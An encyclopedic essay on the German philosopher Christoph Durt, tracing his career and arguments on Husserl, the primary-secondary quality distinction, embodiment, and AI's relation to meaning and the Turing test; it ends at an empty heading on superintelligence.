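# Christoph Durt: career and work on embodiment, technology and artificial intelligence

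## Studies in Germany and California, and a thesis on Husserl (to 2012)

Christoph Durt is a German philosopher who writes about experience, technology and artificial intelligence (AI). He works at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), after research posts in Heidelberg, Vienna, Pullach and Freiburg. He is best known for the claim that large language models can produce meaningful text without understanding it.

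Phenomenology, the tradition Durt comes from, is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), a mathematician by training, founded it around 1900. David Carr, quoted in a book review by Piero Carreras for Phenomenological Reviews, distinguishes phenomenology, the study of how anything at all is given in experience, from metaphysics, the study of what exists, and epistemology, the study of how we can know it. Someone who looks at a house from the street sees one wall and part of a roof, yet experiences a whole house with a back and rooms inside. A phenomenologist tries to describe how that happens, while setting aside what the house is made of.

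"Lifeworld" is Husserl's word for the world as people find it in everyday life, already meaningful. People can tell that a kettle is too hot to touch or that a neighbour is in a bad mood without working it out from measurements. Scientists live in this world too, and a physicist measuring the temperature of a gas still has to see the display and trust the colleague who set up the sensor. Durt uses the word a little more broadly than Husserl, to include culture, language and common sense.

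Embodiment is the view that mind and experience depend on having and using a living body. For example, a cup looks graspable to a creature with hands, and a staircase looks steeper to someone with a bad knee. Philosophers who hold this view reject the idea that the mind is a program that happens to run on a brain.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train on very large amounts of text. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the network's predictions. The finished model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Engineers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

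### From Munich to Santa Cruz

Durt studied philosophy, psychology, computational linguistics and intercultural communication in Heidelberg, Tucson and Munich, and took an MA in Munich in 2005. Computational linguistics, the study of language with the methods of computer science, is notable in hindsight because it includes language models. Durt's doctoral work turned instead to the seventeenth century.

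According to TUM, the Friedrich Ebert Foundation in Germany funded the dissertation from 2005 to 2008, and the University of California, Santa Cruz, covered fees and tuition from 2006, including the higher rate for students from outside the state. So Durt probably moved to California in 2006. Durt studied at Santa Cruz and Berkeley and received the PhD from Santa Cruz in 2012.

Four philosophers supervised the thesis. David Hoy, at Santa Cruz, worked on continental European philosophy, especially hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation) and Michel Foucault. Abraham Stone, also at Santa Cruz, works on the history of philosophy, including Kant and Husserl. Hans Sluga, at Berkeley, has written on Gottlob Frege, Ludwig Wittgenstein and political philosophy. Julian Nida-Rümelin, in Munich, works on rationality and ethics. *Placement*, the UC Santa Cruz philosophy department's list of its graduates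 and their first jobs, names only Hoy as advisor, so he was presumably the one formally responsible.

In Durt's last year at Santa Cruz, his department gave him its award for outstanding teaching assistants. After his doctorate, he worked first as a visiting lecturer at Berkeley and then as a postdoctoral researcher in Heidelberg.

### Two kinds of quality

The University of Freiburg lists the dissertation as a publication in the University of California's eScholarship repository. Its title begins with *The Paradox of the Primary-Secondary Quality Distinction* and also refers to Husserl's "genealogy" of the mathematization of nature. Many philosophers since the seventeenth century have held that primary qualities, such as shape, size and motion, belong to objects themselves, while secondary qualities, such as colour, sound and taste, depend on someone who perceives them. The "mathematization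 of nature" is Husserl's name for the process by which scientists came to treat nature as a set of measurable quantities. A genealogy, in this sense, is a history of an idea that shows what its users take for granted.

Durt had presented an argument on this subject the year before, at the 2011 congress of the German Society for Philosophy. In his slides, Durt (2011) begins by criticizing how universities teach modern philosophy. Lecturers usually start with René Descartes, who resolved to discard all his opinions and look only into his own mind. The familiar problems of how a mind can know an external world and what consciousness is then seem to follow from that fresh start.

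Durt thinks the important change came earlier and concerned first the structure of the world and only later the mind. Galileo had already described the universe as a book written in mathematical language, with triangles and circles for letters. Descartes and John Locke presupposed this picture. If that is right, Descartes kept one very large opinion when he tried to discard all his opinions.

The evidence is what Durt calls a "curious form of reasoning" found in all three writers. Galileo, in *The Assayer* (1623), imagines a world without ears, tongues and noses, and concludes that shapes, numbers and motions would remain but odours, tastes and sounds would not. Locke repeats the exercise in 1689. Descartes applies it to a stone in 1644. He argues that a stone ground to powder loses its hardness but is still a body, so hardness does not belong to the nature of body. Neither does colour, since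 some stones are transparent, nor heaviness, since fire is extremely light and still bodily. He also excludes heat and cold, which leaves only extension in length, breadth and depth.

Nobody carried out any of this. The stone argument also proves less than Descartes wanted. Grinding the stone destroys its particular shape as well as its hardness, and all that survives is that the powder has some shape. The result would hardly seem so obvious to a reader who did not already believe that geometry captures what is real in a body. Durt turns to Husserl to explain where that belief came from.

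### How nature became mathematical

Husserl gives the explanation in *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, the unfinished book of his last years. His account starts with practical skills, such as measuring fields and planing boards flatter and flatter. Geometers then replace the nearly straight edge with a perfectly straight line, which exists nowhere but allows exact results that anyone can check. Real things count as approximations to these ideal figures. By Galileo's time the technique was so old and successful that nobody still asked where it had come from.

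Shapes and motions can be treated this way directly, but colours and warmth cannot. One tomato can be redder than another, but there is no ideal red that relates to tomatoes as the ideal circle relates to wheels, and nobody can lay two reds end to end like two lengths. Describing all of nature mathematically therefore requires what Husserl calls indirect mathematization. On his account, Galileo assumed that every change in a quality like warmth goes together with some change in shape or motion, and calculated with the shape or motion instead.

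Durt accordingly sorts Galileo's qualities by whether they can be mathematized directly. Extension, location, mass, motion, shape, size and number are among those that can. Colours, tastes, odours, sounds, heat and tickling cannot, so they "must" be mathematized through the primary qualities and in relation to a "standard" observer. Durt's quotation marks around both words express much of his criticism. The need to express a tomato's redness in numbers comes from the decision to have a mathematical science of everything, not from the redness itself. On this reading, the boundary between primary and secondary qualities is largely the boundary between what geometers could and could not measure directly, which philosophers then took for a boundary in the things themselves.

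A person with ordinary eyesight sees that the tomato is red. A spectrometer shows that it reflects mostly light with wavelengths above about 600 nanometres. A wavelength is a length, so it belongs with the primary qualities, but the red can't simply be identified with it, because colours and wavelengths do not correspond one to one. A screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light, although none of that light needs to have the wavelength that looks yellow by itself. Working out the colour from the measured light therefore also requires facts about human eyes. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination supplied them by averaging the colour matches of a small group of people, who had adjusted lights in two laboratories until two patches looked the same. The commission called the resulting table of numbers the standard observer. Colour measurement is useful and exact, but it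 still depends on people's reports of what they saw.

Physics has changed greatly since Galileo, which raises the question of whether Husserl's account still applies to it. *Indirect mathematization in the physical sciences* (1992) extends the account to three stages: Galileo's application of Euclid's geometry to matter in motion, the ideal of a fully formal and axiomatic science, and the problems that relativity and quantum mechanics created for that ideal. Durt's 2011 talk concerns the first stage, which is enough to support a claim about Descartes and Locke, though a claim about physics today would also need to cover the other two.

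### Where the paradox lies

The 2011 slides contain the material for a paradox, though they don't use the word. Galileo and Descartes move colour out of the object and into the perceiver. But the perceiver is a living body, and on their account a body has only size, shape, motion and the like, so red can no more be in the head than in the tomato. Descartes came close to admitting this in a passage that Durt quotes, where he wrote that pain and colour are perfectly clear as sensations, but that as things outside the mind there is no way of understanding "what sort of things they are".

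Durt names two positions that philosophers have taken on the problem. Error theorists hold that tomatoes are not red and that everyday statements about colour are false. They must then explain why people who make these false statements pick out ripe fruit so reliably. Dispositionalists hold that being red is a power of the tomato to cause a certain experience in normal perceivers under normal conditions. This allows everyday statements about colour to be true, but it defines a property of a physical object in terms of experience, which the mathematical description had left out. If this is the paradox of the title, it is roughly that philosophers need a perceiver to draw the distinction but have no place for one in nature once they have drawn it.

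A point of translation strengthens Durt's case. In Stillman Drake's standard English version of 1957, Galileo writes that tastes, odours and colours "reside only in the consciousness". The Italian is *corpo sensitivo*, which Durt translates literally as "the sensitive body" because he finds that less misleading. He is right about the Italian. Galileo located colours in an animal's body. Drake's wording puts them in a separate inner realm of consciousness, an idea that belongs to Descartes two decades later, and so repeats the lecture-hall history that Durt complains about.

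The most serious historical difficulty for Durt is the age of the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy*, historians quite commonly say that its seventeenth-century defenders took it from the Greek atomists Leucippus and Democritus. The atomists lived some two thousand years before Galileo and had no mathematical physics, so mathematization cannot be the whole origin of the idea. A narrower claim is still possible, that the atomists may have supplied the contrast between what is real and what only appears, while Galileo supplied a new test for which side a quality falls on, whether it can be measured. The narrower claim is the one that fits the slightly different title UC Santa Cruz has for the thesis, which puts "Modern" before "Primary-Secondary Quality Distinction".

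### "Subjectivity and World" (2023)

Durt returned to Husserl's *Crisis* in "Subjectivity and World", the closing chapter of the collection *Crisis and Lifeworld* (2023), which grew out of a 2018 conference in Wuppertal. The chapter deals more with the word "crisis" in Husserl's title than with colours and shapes.

Miechels (2023), in *Husserl and Heidegger on Galileo's mathematization of nature*, describes the crisis Husserl saw in the sciences as a loss of direction, in which scientists trust their method so uncritically that they have lost sight of what the sciences were originally for. Husserl did not think that physics was failing. *Science and the Lebenswelt* (2022) explains that the crisis is not internal to science and that philosophers should not try to repair scientific method. The crisis is linked to the older argument, because if only the measurable counts as real, people can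 learn nothing from a science of the real about the world they live in.

Scholars have argued over how many crises Husserl meant and which of them causes which. In the passages that Phenomenological Reviews quotes, Durt treats the crises as branches of one common issue and writes that "it does not really matter" whether science's loss of meaning for life is a consequence of the crisis or a part of it. He took the same approach in 2011, when he traced several problems that philosophers usually treat separately, among them consciousness and the perceiver, to a single change in the picture of the world.

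Durt now also criticizes Husserl's use of the word "crisis". In medicine, a crisis is a turning point after which the patient either recovers or dies. Durt objects that the word cannot describe outcomes that come in degrees, and he asks philosophers to find new metaphors. Carreras finds this a "somewhat dramatic conclusion" to a volume about crisis. The objection is still fair, because a situation that has lasted since the 1930s is hard to call a turning point, and the sciences have survived it. The objection also sets Durt apart from two other contributors, Klaus Held and Ismail el Mossadeq, who say that digital technology makes Husserl's crisis worse. Durt also extends the analysis from a mathematized to a digitized lifeworld, but by his own argument he would need a word other than "crisis" for what is happening there.

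## Embodiment research in Heidelberg and Vienna, and a first paper on machines and meaning (2013–2018)

After the lectureship at Berkeley, research grants funded most of Durt's work, first in Heidelberg and later in Vienna. TUM lists three fellowships: one from the European Union in a network called TESIS (2013–14), one from the German Research Foundation (2015–16) and an individual Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship from the EU (2016–18). The list doesn't include the host institutions or a date for Berkeley.

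Vienna certainly hosted the last grant. *Embodiment, Intersubjectivity, and the Minimal Self*, a record in CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, dates the project from 1 July 2016 to 30 June 2018 and lists two workshops at the University of Vienna. In *From Calculus to Language Game*, the 2018 paper on machines and meaning, Durt also gives Vienna as his affiliation and thanks the EU for the fellowship.

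Heidelberg very probably hosted the other two. Heidelberg University Hospital's *Towards an Embodied Theory of Intersubjectivity* describes TESIS as a training network on how people relate to one another through their bodies. In *Shared intentional engagement through language and phenomenal experience*, Durt (2014) gives the hospital's phenomenological section as his address. The article has no funding statement, so connecting TESIS to his work there remains an inference. The German grant came from "Cultural Dynamics in Globalised Worlds", a Heidelberg University programme. In its 2014 call, the university offered its own doctoral students and postdocs 1,200 euros a month for six months, and the postdocs had to be without a job or other funding. Durt's fellowship came from a later round, whose terms may have differed.

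### A philosopher in a psychiatric hospital

Thomas Fuchs, who holds doctorates in medicine and philosophy, heads the hospital's section for phenomenological psychopathology and psychotherapy. According to Heidelberg University Hospital's *Associates*, psychologists and philosophers there study the structure of experience and how mental illness changes it, especially people's experience of themselves, their bodies and others. Psychiatry in Heidelberg has long had ties to philosophy. Karl Jaspers worked at the clinic as a young psychiatrist before becoming a philosopher, and Fuchs has helped lead a complete edition of Jaspers's works since 2012.

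When a patient with schizophrenia says that the thoughts in her head belong to someone else, her psychiatrist first has to work out what she means. She may not recognise the thoughts as hers, or she may find them in her own mind but feel that someone else is doing the thinking. Philosophers describe the first as a change in the sense of ownership and the second as a change in the sense of agency, and it takes careful questioning to tell which has occurred.

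Philosophers also learn about habit from patients. Some people with schizophrenia feel that they must reflect on even the most ordinary actions, which can stop them from acting. Healthy people rarely notice how much they leave to habit, because they do things like buttoning a shirt without thinking.

Fuchs is wary of treating the mind as a closed inner space. In *What Is the Role of Philosophy in Psychiatry, Thomas Fuchs?*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy journal niin & näin, he describes emotions as relational and bodily, and denies that the unconscious is a hidden chamber deep in the psyche. Durt's 2014 article also criticizes the view of the mind as a closed inner space.

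### Whether pain and colour are private

Psychologists had two standard explanations of how people know other minds: people either apply an informal theory of how minds work to the behaviour they see, or imagine themselves in the other person's place. Durt objects that both start from an observer, and observation goes only one way. A man seen through a window may not know that anyone is watching him, whereas two people in conversation answer each other, form expectations and take on obligations.

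He therefore introduces "shared intentional engagement", which people have when they relate together to the same thing, such as an object, a belief or a symbol. Two friends discussing a film have it, but they lose it if one of them is thinking of the remake, because they are then talking past each other. A mother and a small child looking at the same dog can have it before the child can speak.

Pain is the difficult case because nobody else can have my pain. Durt accepts this, but argues that others can know what it is like. His argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To call today's feeling "pain", I have to recognise it as the same kind of feeling as earlier ones, and for that I need criteria. Even if I only called it "this feeling", I would need some way of telling which later feelings counted as "this". Other people can in principle learn such criteria, so what I mean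 by "pain" is not private.

Durt adds an argument about colour. Someone who saw yellow where others see blue, and blue where others see yellow, would sooner or later give the wrong answer about which of two things is brighter, because yellow looks brighter than blue. If that person's experiences of bright and dark were also switched, Durt thinks other mismatches would show up, because hue, saturation and brightness are unevenly distributed across the colours. He also cites Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 claim that basic colour words in many languages cluster around the same typical shades, which counts against the view that each language divides up the colours arbitrarily.

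The colour argument is the weaker of the two. It shows that people share the relations between colours, such as which ones are brighter or more alike. A sceptic can accept this and still say that red might feel different to two people who see the same relations. Durt allows for this slightly, saying that inverted colours are possible at most "to a very limited degree". Even so, the article goes a step further than his dissertation, which described how Galileo and Descartes moved colour out of the tomato and into the perceiver. In the article, he denies that this move makes colour private.

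### Winks, twitches and texts

With Fuchs and the philosopher Christian Tewes, Durt edited *Embodiment, Enaction, and Culture* (MIT Press, 2017), which has twenty chapters. Enaction is the view that a living being brings forth a meaningful world through its activity rather than merely representing a given one. The biologist Francisco Varela gave the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar, a molecule that is food only for creatures that can live on it.

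In *Introduction*, Tewes, Durt and Fuchs argue that earlier books on embodiment had covered biology and psychology but left culture largely unexplored. They say that humans make sense of their surroundings mostly together, beginning in infancy, when children are less inclined to play with a toy if their mothers have shown disgust at it. The editors hold that the significance of the shared world becomes apparent through what people do in it, though people do not invent that world.

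Durt's own chapter in the volume, *Consciousness, Culture, and Significance*, begins with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to an accomplice. A film of the two might show no difference. Ryle calls a description of the eyelid's movement "thin" and one that includes the message "thick". A description of a third boy practising a parody of a clumsy wink would be thicker still.

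Adding detail to a thin description does not capture the meaning, and even a perfect sound recording of someone thinking aloud gets no closer to it than a parrot does. Durt says much the same about the brain. A complete description of someone's brain processes would not show what the person was thinking unless it also related those processes to what the thought was about. He concludes that people think with their brains, but thinking is not *in* the brain.

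The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description famous and called culture an "ensemble of texts". Durt objects that much of a culture is never put into words. People learn how close to stand to a stranger and how often to touch a friend, usually without anyone telling them. Durt adds that "texts cannot be understood without understanding the underlying forms of behavior". He admits that Geertz's method was better than the metaphor implies, since Geertz lived among the people he studied.

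That sentence is about anthropologists, though it would fit in Durt's later work on chatbots. The chapter mentions computers only briefly, as "symbolic machines" that manipulate ideal and formal objects. Durt cites his dissertation on how these objects differ from the things we experience, and so extends his account of how geometers idealized nature to what computers work with.

### The person in the mirror

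The Vienna project was about the "minimal self", a term that the philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi use for the bare sense that an experience is one's own. Someone who stubs a toe feels the pain as their own without having to work out whose it is. In the project plan on CORDIS, Durt proposed to show that this sense is part of experience itself, and that it depends on other people more than Zahavi had acknowledged.

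According to the final report on CORDIS, the minimal self can relate to the world only because it belongs to an embodied being in a community. The project also produced the prediction that disturbances of the self in psychiatric patients should go together with disturbances in how they experience time and the shared world. Durt used this prediction to explain observations from studies of schizophrenia. He also rejected the popular claim that brain science has proved there is no self. His argument works only against people who deny even the minimal self, since someone who denies only a lasting inner owner of experiences could agree with most of it.

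Durt wrote an article in *Husserl Studies* on what Husserl called the paradox of subjectivity. TUM lists it under 2019 and the University of Freiburg under 2020. The paradox is that I seem to be a small part of the world and also someone who has the whole world in view. When I look in a mirror, I see a body with a size and a place, like the wardrobe behind it, but I am also the one to whom both appear.

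The problem can't be solved by saying that "I" has two unrelated meanings, like "bat", because the two are related. If I shut my eyes, which is a small event in the world, everything I was looking at disappears from view. A more popular solution is that there is one self and two viewpoints on it, like views of a hill from the north and the south. But both of those views show a thing in the landscape, and the self to whom the landscape appears is not in it in the same way. The solution therefore doesn't explain how the self in the world and the self to whom the world appears could be one.

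Durt's colleagues in Heidelberg worked on the idea that the self is a living body. He thinks this idea is true but does not solve the problem, because the living body is both in the world and aware of it, and we still need to know how it can be both. Durt concludes that nobody can fully remove the paradox, because it has its roots in ordinary consciousness. Whenever I think of myself as something that others could observe, I separate that person from the one doing the thinking, usually without noticing. His conclusion depends on this last claim, since the failure of several solutions does not prove that no solution exists. He supports the claim with Jean-Paul Sartre's descriptions of self-awareness and with reports of self-alienation in schizophrenia.

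### The step to artificial intelligence

The plan for the Vienna project did not mention AI. According to the final report on CORDIS, the work "led to an application" to the question of how far technology can replicate or simulate human cognition. The answer in the report is that cognition is more than calculation and requires a conscious subject. In the 2018 paper, Durt gives another reason for taking up the topic, arguing that technology that deals with meaning forces us to rethink what human understanding is.

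Both are reasons why a philosopher should study AI rather than personal motives. Durt's early training in computational linguistics and his dissertation on mathematized nature may have contributed to his interest in AI, but that is only an inference from the order of his studies and publications.

### The Turing test and the Chinese Room

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question "Can machines think?" In its familiar form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell. Durt stresses that a machine could pass without thinking, because the test shows only how well the machine simulates a thinking person within certain limits.

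Durt expected some machines to pass some versions of the Turing test, since judges make mistakes and have limited time. ELIZA, a simple mid-1960s program, convinced some users by imitating a psychotherapist who turns the patient's own statements into replies. A free conversation is much harder for a machine, because the judge can ask for a poem or a childhood memory, or start to flirt, and the machine would also need to make the mistakes a human makes. Durt returned to the judge's role in 2022, and later held that machines had passed the test "in the wild".

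The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection to the idea of thinking machines in 1980. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer also only follows rules for symbols, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

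Durt objects to Searle's assumption that a book of rules for shapes could produce good answers to anything a Chinese speaker might ask. He says such rules probably exist only in philosophy and fairy tales. We can sort of imagine the book, as we can imagine a talking teapot, but that does not make it possible. Durt grants that Searle borrows the assumption from his opponents to refute them, but he still thinks the story does harm, because readers argue about "real" understanding and take the perfect imitation for granted.

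This was a good point in 2018, but engineers have since built language models that do what the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room was supposed to do. A person could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand, though for a model with a hundred billion numbers, at one multiplication a second, each piece of a word would take about three thousand years. Nobody wrote the model's rules down as rules of Chinese, but it can imitate a Chinese speaker, which makes Searle's question about understanding harder to put off.

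### Three senses of "information"

Durt thinks people credit computers with understanding partly because "information" has several meanings. He distinguishes three, which a digital thermometer illustrates. Its circuits switch between electrical states, which is information in the technical sense. The display shows 39.4, which is information in a second sense, a number that represents something in nature. A father reads the number and learns that his daughter has a fever and can't go to school, which is information in the ordinary sense, a meaningful fact.

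The device directly handles only the electrical states. People supply the rest so easily that they may think the machine did it. Durt makes the same criticism of Daniel Dennett, who imagined a novel-writing machine that understands nothing and used it to argue that a self, too, could come from mechanical processes. Such a machine puts black dots on paper, and there is no novel without someone who can read them. Durt is right that a text needs a reader, but this leaves open whether the reader must be human.

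Durt's work on Galileo had shown that people represented nature in numbers centuries before the computer. Here he also draws on Martin Heidegger, who wrote that modern technology treats nature as a stock of resources and as a "system of information". Durt calls information technology the purest form of technology because, at the most basic level, it performs the simplest operations on the simplest states, 0 and 1. He uses "cognitive technology" for technology that goes further and recognises, changes or creates meaning, and he asks what abilities it would need.

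### From calculus to language games

The answer comes from a change in Wittgenstein's thinking. In his first book, the *Tractatus* (1921), Wittgenstein held that everything we can say meaningfully fits into a calculus, a strict system of rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. On this view, only sentences that are true or false have meaning, so "Good morning" and "Shut the door!" have none.

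By 1933 he had changed his mind. He told his students in Cambridge that we can seldom state the rules for the words we use, and that this is not a failing, because often there are no exact rules. Insisting on them would be like assuming that children playing with a ball must always be following strict rules. An instruction like "Stand roughly there" is vague but works perfectly well. He began to use the term "language games" for language together with the activities in which people use it. In one of them, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings a slab.

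Durt points out that Wittgenstein never completely gave up comparing language to a calculus. Some language games, such as doing sums, still come close to one. Computers are very good at calculi, so anyone who thinks that all language is a calculus will expect machines to master language soon. Durt finds this expectation among the founders of AI, who wrote in 1955 that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

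Durt calls adding up a bill rigid rule-following. The rule is strict, and everyone who applies it correctly gets the same total. Even here he doubts that computers literally follow rules, and he agrees with Max Bennett and Peter Hacker that they do so no more than planets comply with laws. A person who follows a rule can also notice a mistake, justify a step or teach the rule to someone else.

In creative rule-following, people choose how to apply the rules and also change them or make up new ones. Suppose a woman in a dull meeting texts a friend, "Light drizzle of slides, thunder expected at three." He answers that he is evacuating the coast and will save her a seat by the coffee machine. Neither of them had announced a rule that they would talk about the meeting as weather, but he followed it and extended it from forecasts to evacuations, and she understood. A random answer would have spoiled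 the joke, and a second forecast would have been a bit dull. Durt says that neither a random generator nor rigid rules would be enough to simulate this, and that players can follow such changes because they share a human nature and a culture.

This is the most interesting part of the paper, but it does not distinguish rigid steps from rigid behaviour. In later systems, rigid steps produced flexible behaviour. Every step inside a language model is rigid arithmetic, yet the model can continue the joke about the weather. Durt had not ruled this out. He wrote only that it is "by no means obvious" that rigid rules can simulate all creative rule-following, and he expected neural networks to do intelligent things that nobody could explain. His position was more careful than the flat claim in the project report that cognition requires a conscious subject.

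Durt's remark about robots has held up less well. He suggested that engineers might find it harder to automate intricate exchanges of text messages than to make a robot that copies a human's looks and outward behaviour, because short messages leave so much unsaid. Someone who writes "Fine" may be content or furious, and the reader has to know the sender, the situation and often the culture to tell which.

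The opposite happened. Within about five years, chatbots were holding long, intricate conversations, while no robot could pass for a person even from across a room. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make machines do well on reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, and a philosopher of embodiment had more reason than most to expect this pattern. Durt was right that much goes unstated in text, but he underestimated how much of it machines could learn from other texts.

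## AI in everyday experience: projects, prize essays and warnings (2019 onwards)

Durt's work on AI was a side result of his fellowship in Vienna, which ended in June 2018. Over the next five years AI became his main subject, first at the Parmenides Foundation in Pullach, near Munich, and then at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS). The foundation studies how people think about complex matters. Its executive director is Julian Nida-Rümelin, one of the four supervisors of Durt's dissertation.

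Nida-Rümelin was also the principal investigator of the Pullach project. It ran from 1 April 2020 to 31 March 2021 with a planning grant of 129,500 euros, according to the funder's record, VolkswagenStiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and its Integration into the World of Human Meaning*. In the Parmenides Foundation's project description of the same title, the researchers proposed to build a simulated environment and compare how people responded to the same stimuli. They also wanted to study the "co-evolution" of humans and AI in autonomous driving, where cars learn by imitating people or by trial, error and reward.

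The Freiburg project followed from 2021 to 2023, with money from an EU scheme that co-finances fellowships. According to the University of Freiburg, Durt wanted to use classical phenomenology to study AI and its relation to human experience, to remedy the neglect of phenomenology in the philosophy of technology, and to reconsider Husserl's concepts of lifeworld and mathematization in the light of new technology. His complaint about neglect was aimed at the American philosopher Don Ihde, who had founded postphenomenology, a school that studies how tools shape people's experience. Durt thought Ihde had dismissed Husserl's work on science without examining it properly.

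### The body in virtual reality

In 2019 Durt won an essay prize from the German journal *Phänomenologische Forschungen*, which had asked what the body, as a condition of all experience, can still mean in the digital age. In *The Computation of Bodily, Embodied, and Virtual Reality* (2020), he uses Husserl's account of how nature became mathematical to explain the apparent and the real loss of the body. He then draws on Heidegger and on Günther Anders, a philosopher who described people as parts of a machine, to argue that using humans as a source of data ties their bodies more deeply into the digital world. A watch that counts its owner's steps and heartbeats is a simple example.

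Virtual reality seems to reverse the loss, because a headset works only if the picture changes when the wearer turns her head. Durt explains this by turning around Husserl's claim that science dresses the world in a "garb of ideas", a mathematical description that fits so well that people mistake it for the world itself. In virtual reality, the digital equipment covers the person instead. Sensors turn her movements into numbers, and a computer turns numbers back into things she sees and hears.

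In a later essay, Durt points out that a person reading a mercury thermometer is the "analog-digital converter", since she decides which number best fits the height of the column. A headset does the conversion automatically and in both directions. Virtual reality brings renewed attention to the body, but largely as something to measure, and Durt later gave the enormous increase in collectable data as a reason companies are interested in the technology.

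### Neither a tool nor a mind

Durt gives the fullest statement of his position in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. He rejects what he describes as the two usual ways of thinking about AI: as an object, like a tool, or as a subject, a being that experiences and understands.

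Durt accepts that people use AI as a tool, and that tools are never neutral, since they make some actions easier and discourage others. But an AI system can also process meaningful data and act on it in ways that would require understanding if a human did the same. A nuclear power plant, however advanced, does not deal with meaning. Television does affect meaning and experience, but he expects it to look primitive beside AI that adapts actively to each situation.

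Durt thinks the tempting conclusion that the system understands often combines an animistic idea, that software has a mind, with a materialist one, that brains are computers. He also says that most AI in use is not designed to simulate people, because machines do best when they use their own strengths, such as processing huge amounts of data quickly. That was a fair description when he wrote it. The handbook came out on 28 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI that talks like a person soon became part of ordinary life.

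Durt's own definition still holds after that change. He says AI is intelligent because it navigates and changes the lifeworld in ways that make sense to humans, whatever goes on inside it. His further claim that no earlier technology has operated on the meaningful aspects of the world is too strong. A traffic light with a sensor in the road turns green for a waiting car, and drivers understand what green means. A modern AI system is enormously different from that traffic light, but the difference looks like one of degree.

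In *Extended human agency* (2024), the Munich philosopher Jörg Noller builds on Durt's chapter. He also rejects both the object and the subject view, and sees AI as an extension of human action. When someone translates a letter with AI, the purpose is hers, and the texts the system learned from also reflect other people's purposes. For Noller, the distinction between human and machine therefore matters less and less, while Durt insists that it remains radical. Noller's view fits the translated letter well, but less well when a shop uses AI to influence a customer, because the AI then extends the shop's agency to the customer's disadvantage.

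### What the judge adds to the Turing test

Durt traces the habit of comparing AI directly with humans to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging texts with both. Turing called the judge an "interrogator", but Durt prefers "evaluator" because asking questions is only one of the seven roles he finds. The others are reader, interpreter, interlocutor, conversation partner, evaluator and judge.

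Durt argues that the evaluator in a Turing test supplies the understanding that people afterwards credit to the machine. An evaluator who receives the message "Burnt the toast again. Mother would have laughed", for example, has to gather that the mother is probably dead and reply tactfully before deciding whether a machine wrote it. Turing had hoped to avoid difficult questions about what thinking is, but in Durt's view he only passed them on to the evaluator, who may answer them by gut feeling.

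The setup also makes it easy to confuse two meanings of "intelligent". A pupil who copies an answer from the teacher's manual hands in an intelligent solution, but did not reach it intelligently. The evaluator sees only solutions, so she cannot tell whether they were reached intelligently. For Durt, passing the test can therefore be a practical criterion for calling a machine intelligent, but never a proof, and it partly measures how easily people let themselves be fooled.

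All this shows that the evaluator understands the texts, but not that the machine doesn't, since a letter from a friend also needs a reader, even though the friend understands it. For the claim that the machine doesn't understand, Durt relies on earlier philosophers and researchers, including Leibniz and Searle, who argued that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He wants to know how a system that only handles symbols can still act sensibly in the human world, and says explicitly that he doesn't want to add another argument about what computers cannot do.

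For this purpose he reduces the three senses of "information" from his 2018 paper to two senses of "data": bare symbols, and symbols from which people can learn something about the world, such as 8,849 for Mount Everest's approximate height in metres.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed an everyday test in which a machine must enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Durt likes that this test does not hide the machine's surroundings, but objects that it still compares machines directly with people. He also thinks making coffee is much simpler than an open-ended conversation, the same ranking that had misled him about robots and text messages in 2018.

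### A car at a stop sign

Durt's main example outside the Turing test is a self-driving car that has to "recognize" a stop sign. He puts the word in quotation marks because the car may do something quite different from what people do.

The car's camera turns light from the sign into a grid of numbers. A neural network, trained on many pictures of roads, calculates that the pattern very probably belongs to a stop sign. Other software works out where the stop line is and applies the brakes. The car can do this without knowing what an order is. A human driver understands the sign as an order to stop, and knows that a stop sign lying on the back of a lorry is not an order.

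To stop when it should, a self-driving car also has to do more than detect a stop sign. A woman at the kerb may want to cross or may be waiting for a friend, and another driver may wave the car through. Durt stresses that people on the road neither follow rules strictly nor behave at random, but act on habits, conventions and their understanding of the situation. The car has to take account of all this through data.

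He describes the relations between humans, AI, data and the lifeworld as one system:

| Part | At the junction |
|---|---|
| Humans | See the sign as a demand and understand what the others intend |
| AI | Receives sensor input, processes it and operates the brakes |
| Data | Stand for the sign, the road and the people, as long as the rest of the system connects them |
| Lifeworld | The junction as people experience it, with its rules, habits and expectations |

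The numbers in the car's computer represent a stop sign only because engineers connected them to a camera, people labelled the training pictures that showed stop signs, and other road users understand what the car does when it stops. Durt calls this bridging the gap between data and meaning, and says that the gap remains even when it is bridged. We therefore don't need to attribute understanding to the computer to explain how the car stops correctly.

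This is a good account of how the car fits into traffic. Durt also uses it to claim that putting a computer into a robot cannot give it experience, because the robot still relates to the world only through data. But a human brain also receives nothing from the street except electrical signals from the eyes and ears. Durt could answer, as he did in 2017, that the person sees the sign, not the brain, but a defender of robots can say the same about the robot and its computer. To distinguish the two cases, Durt needs an argument about what a living body has that a robot's body lacks, and the chapter doesn't give one.

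### Superintelligence and supervision

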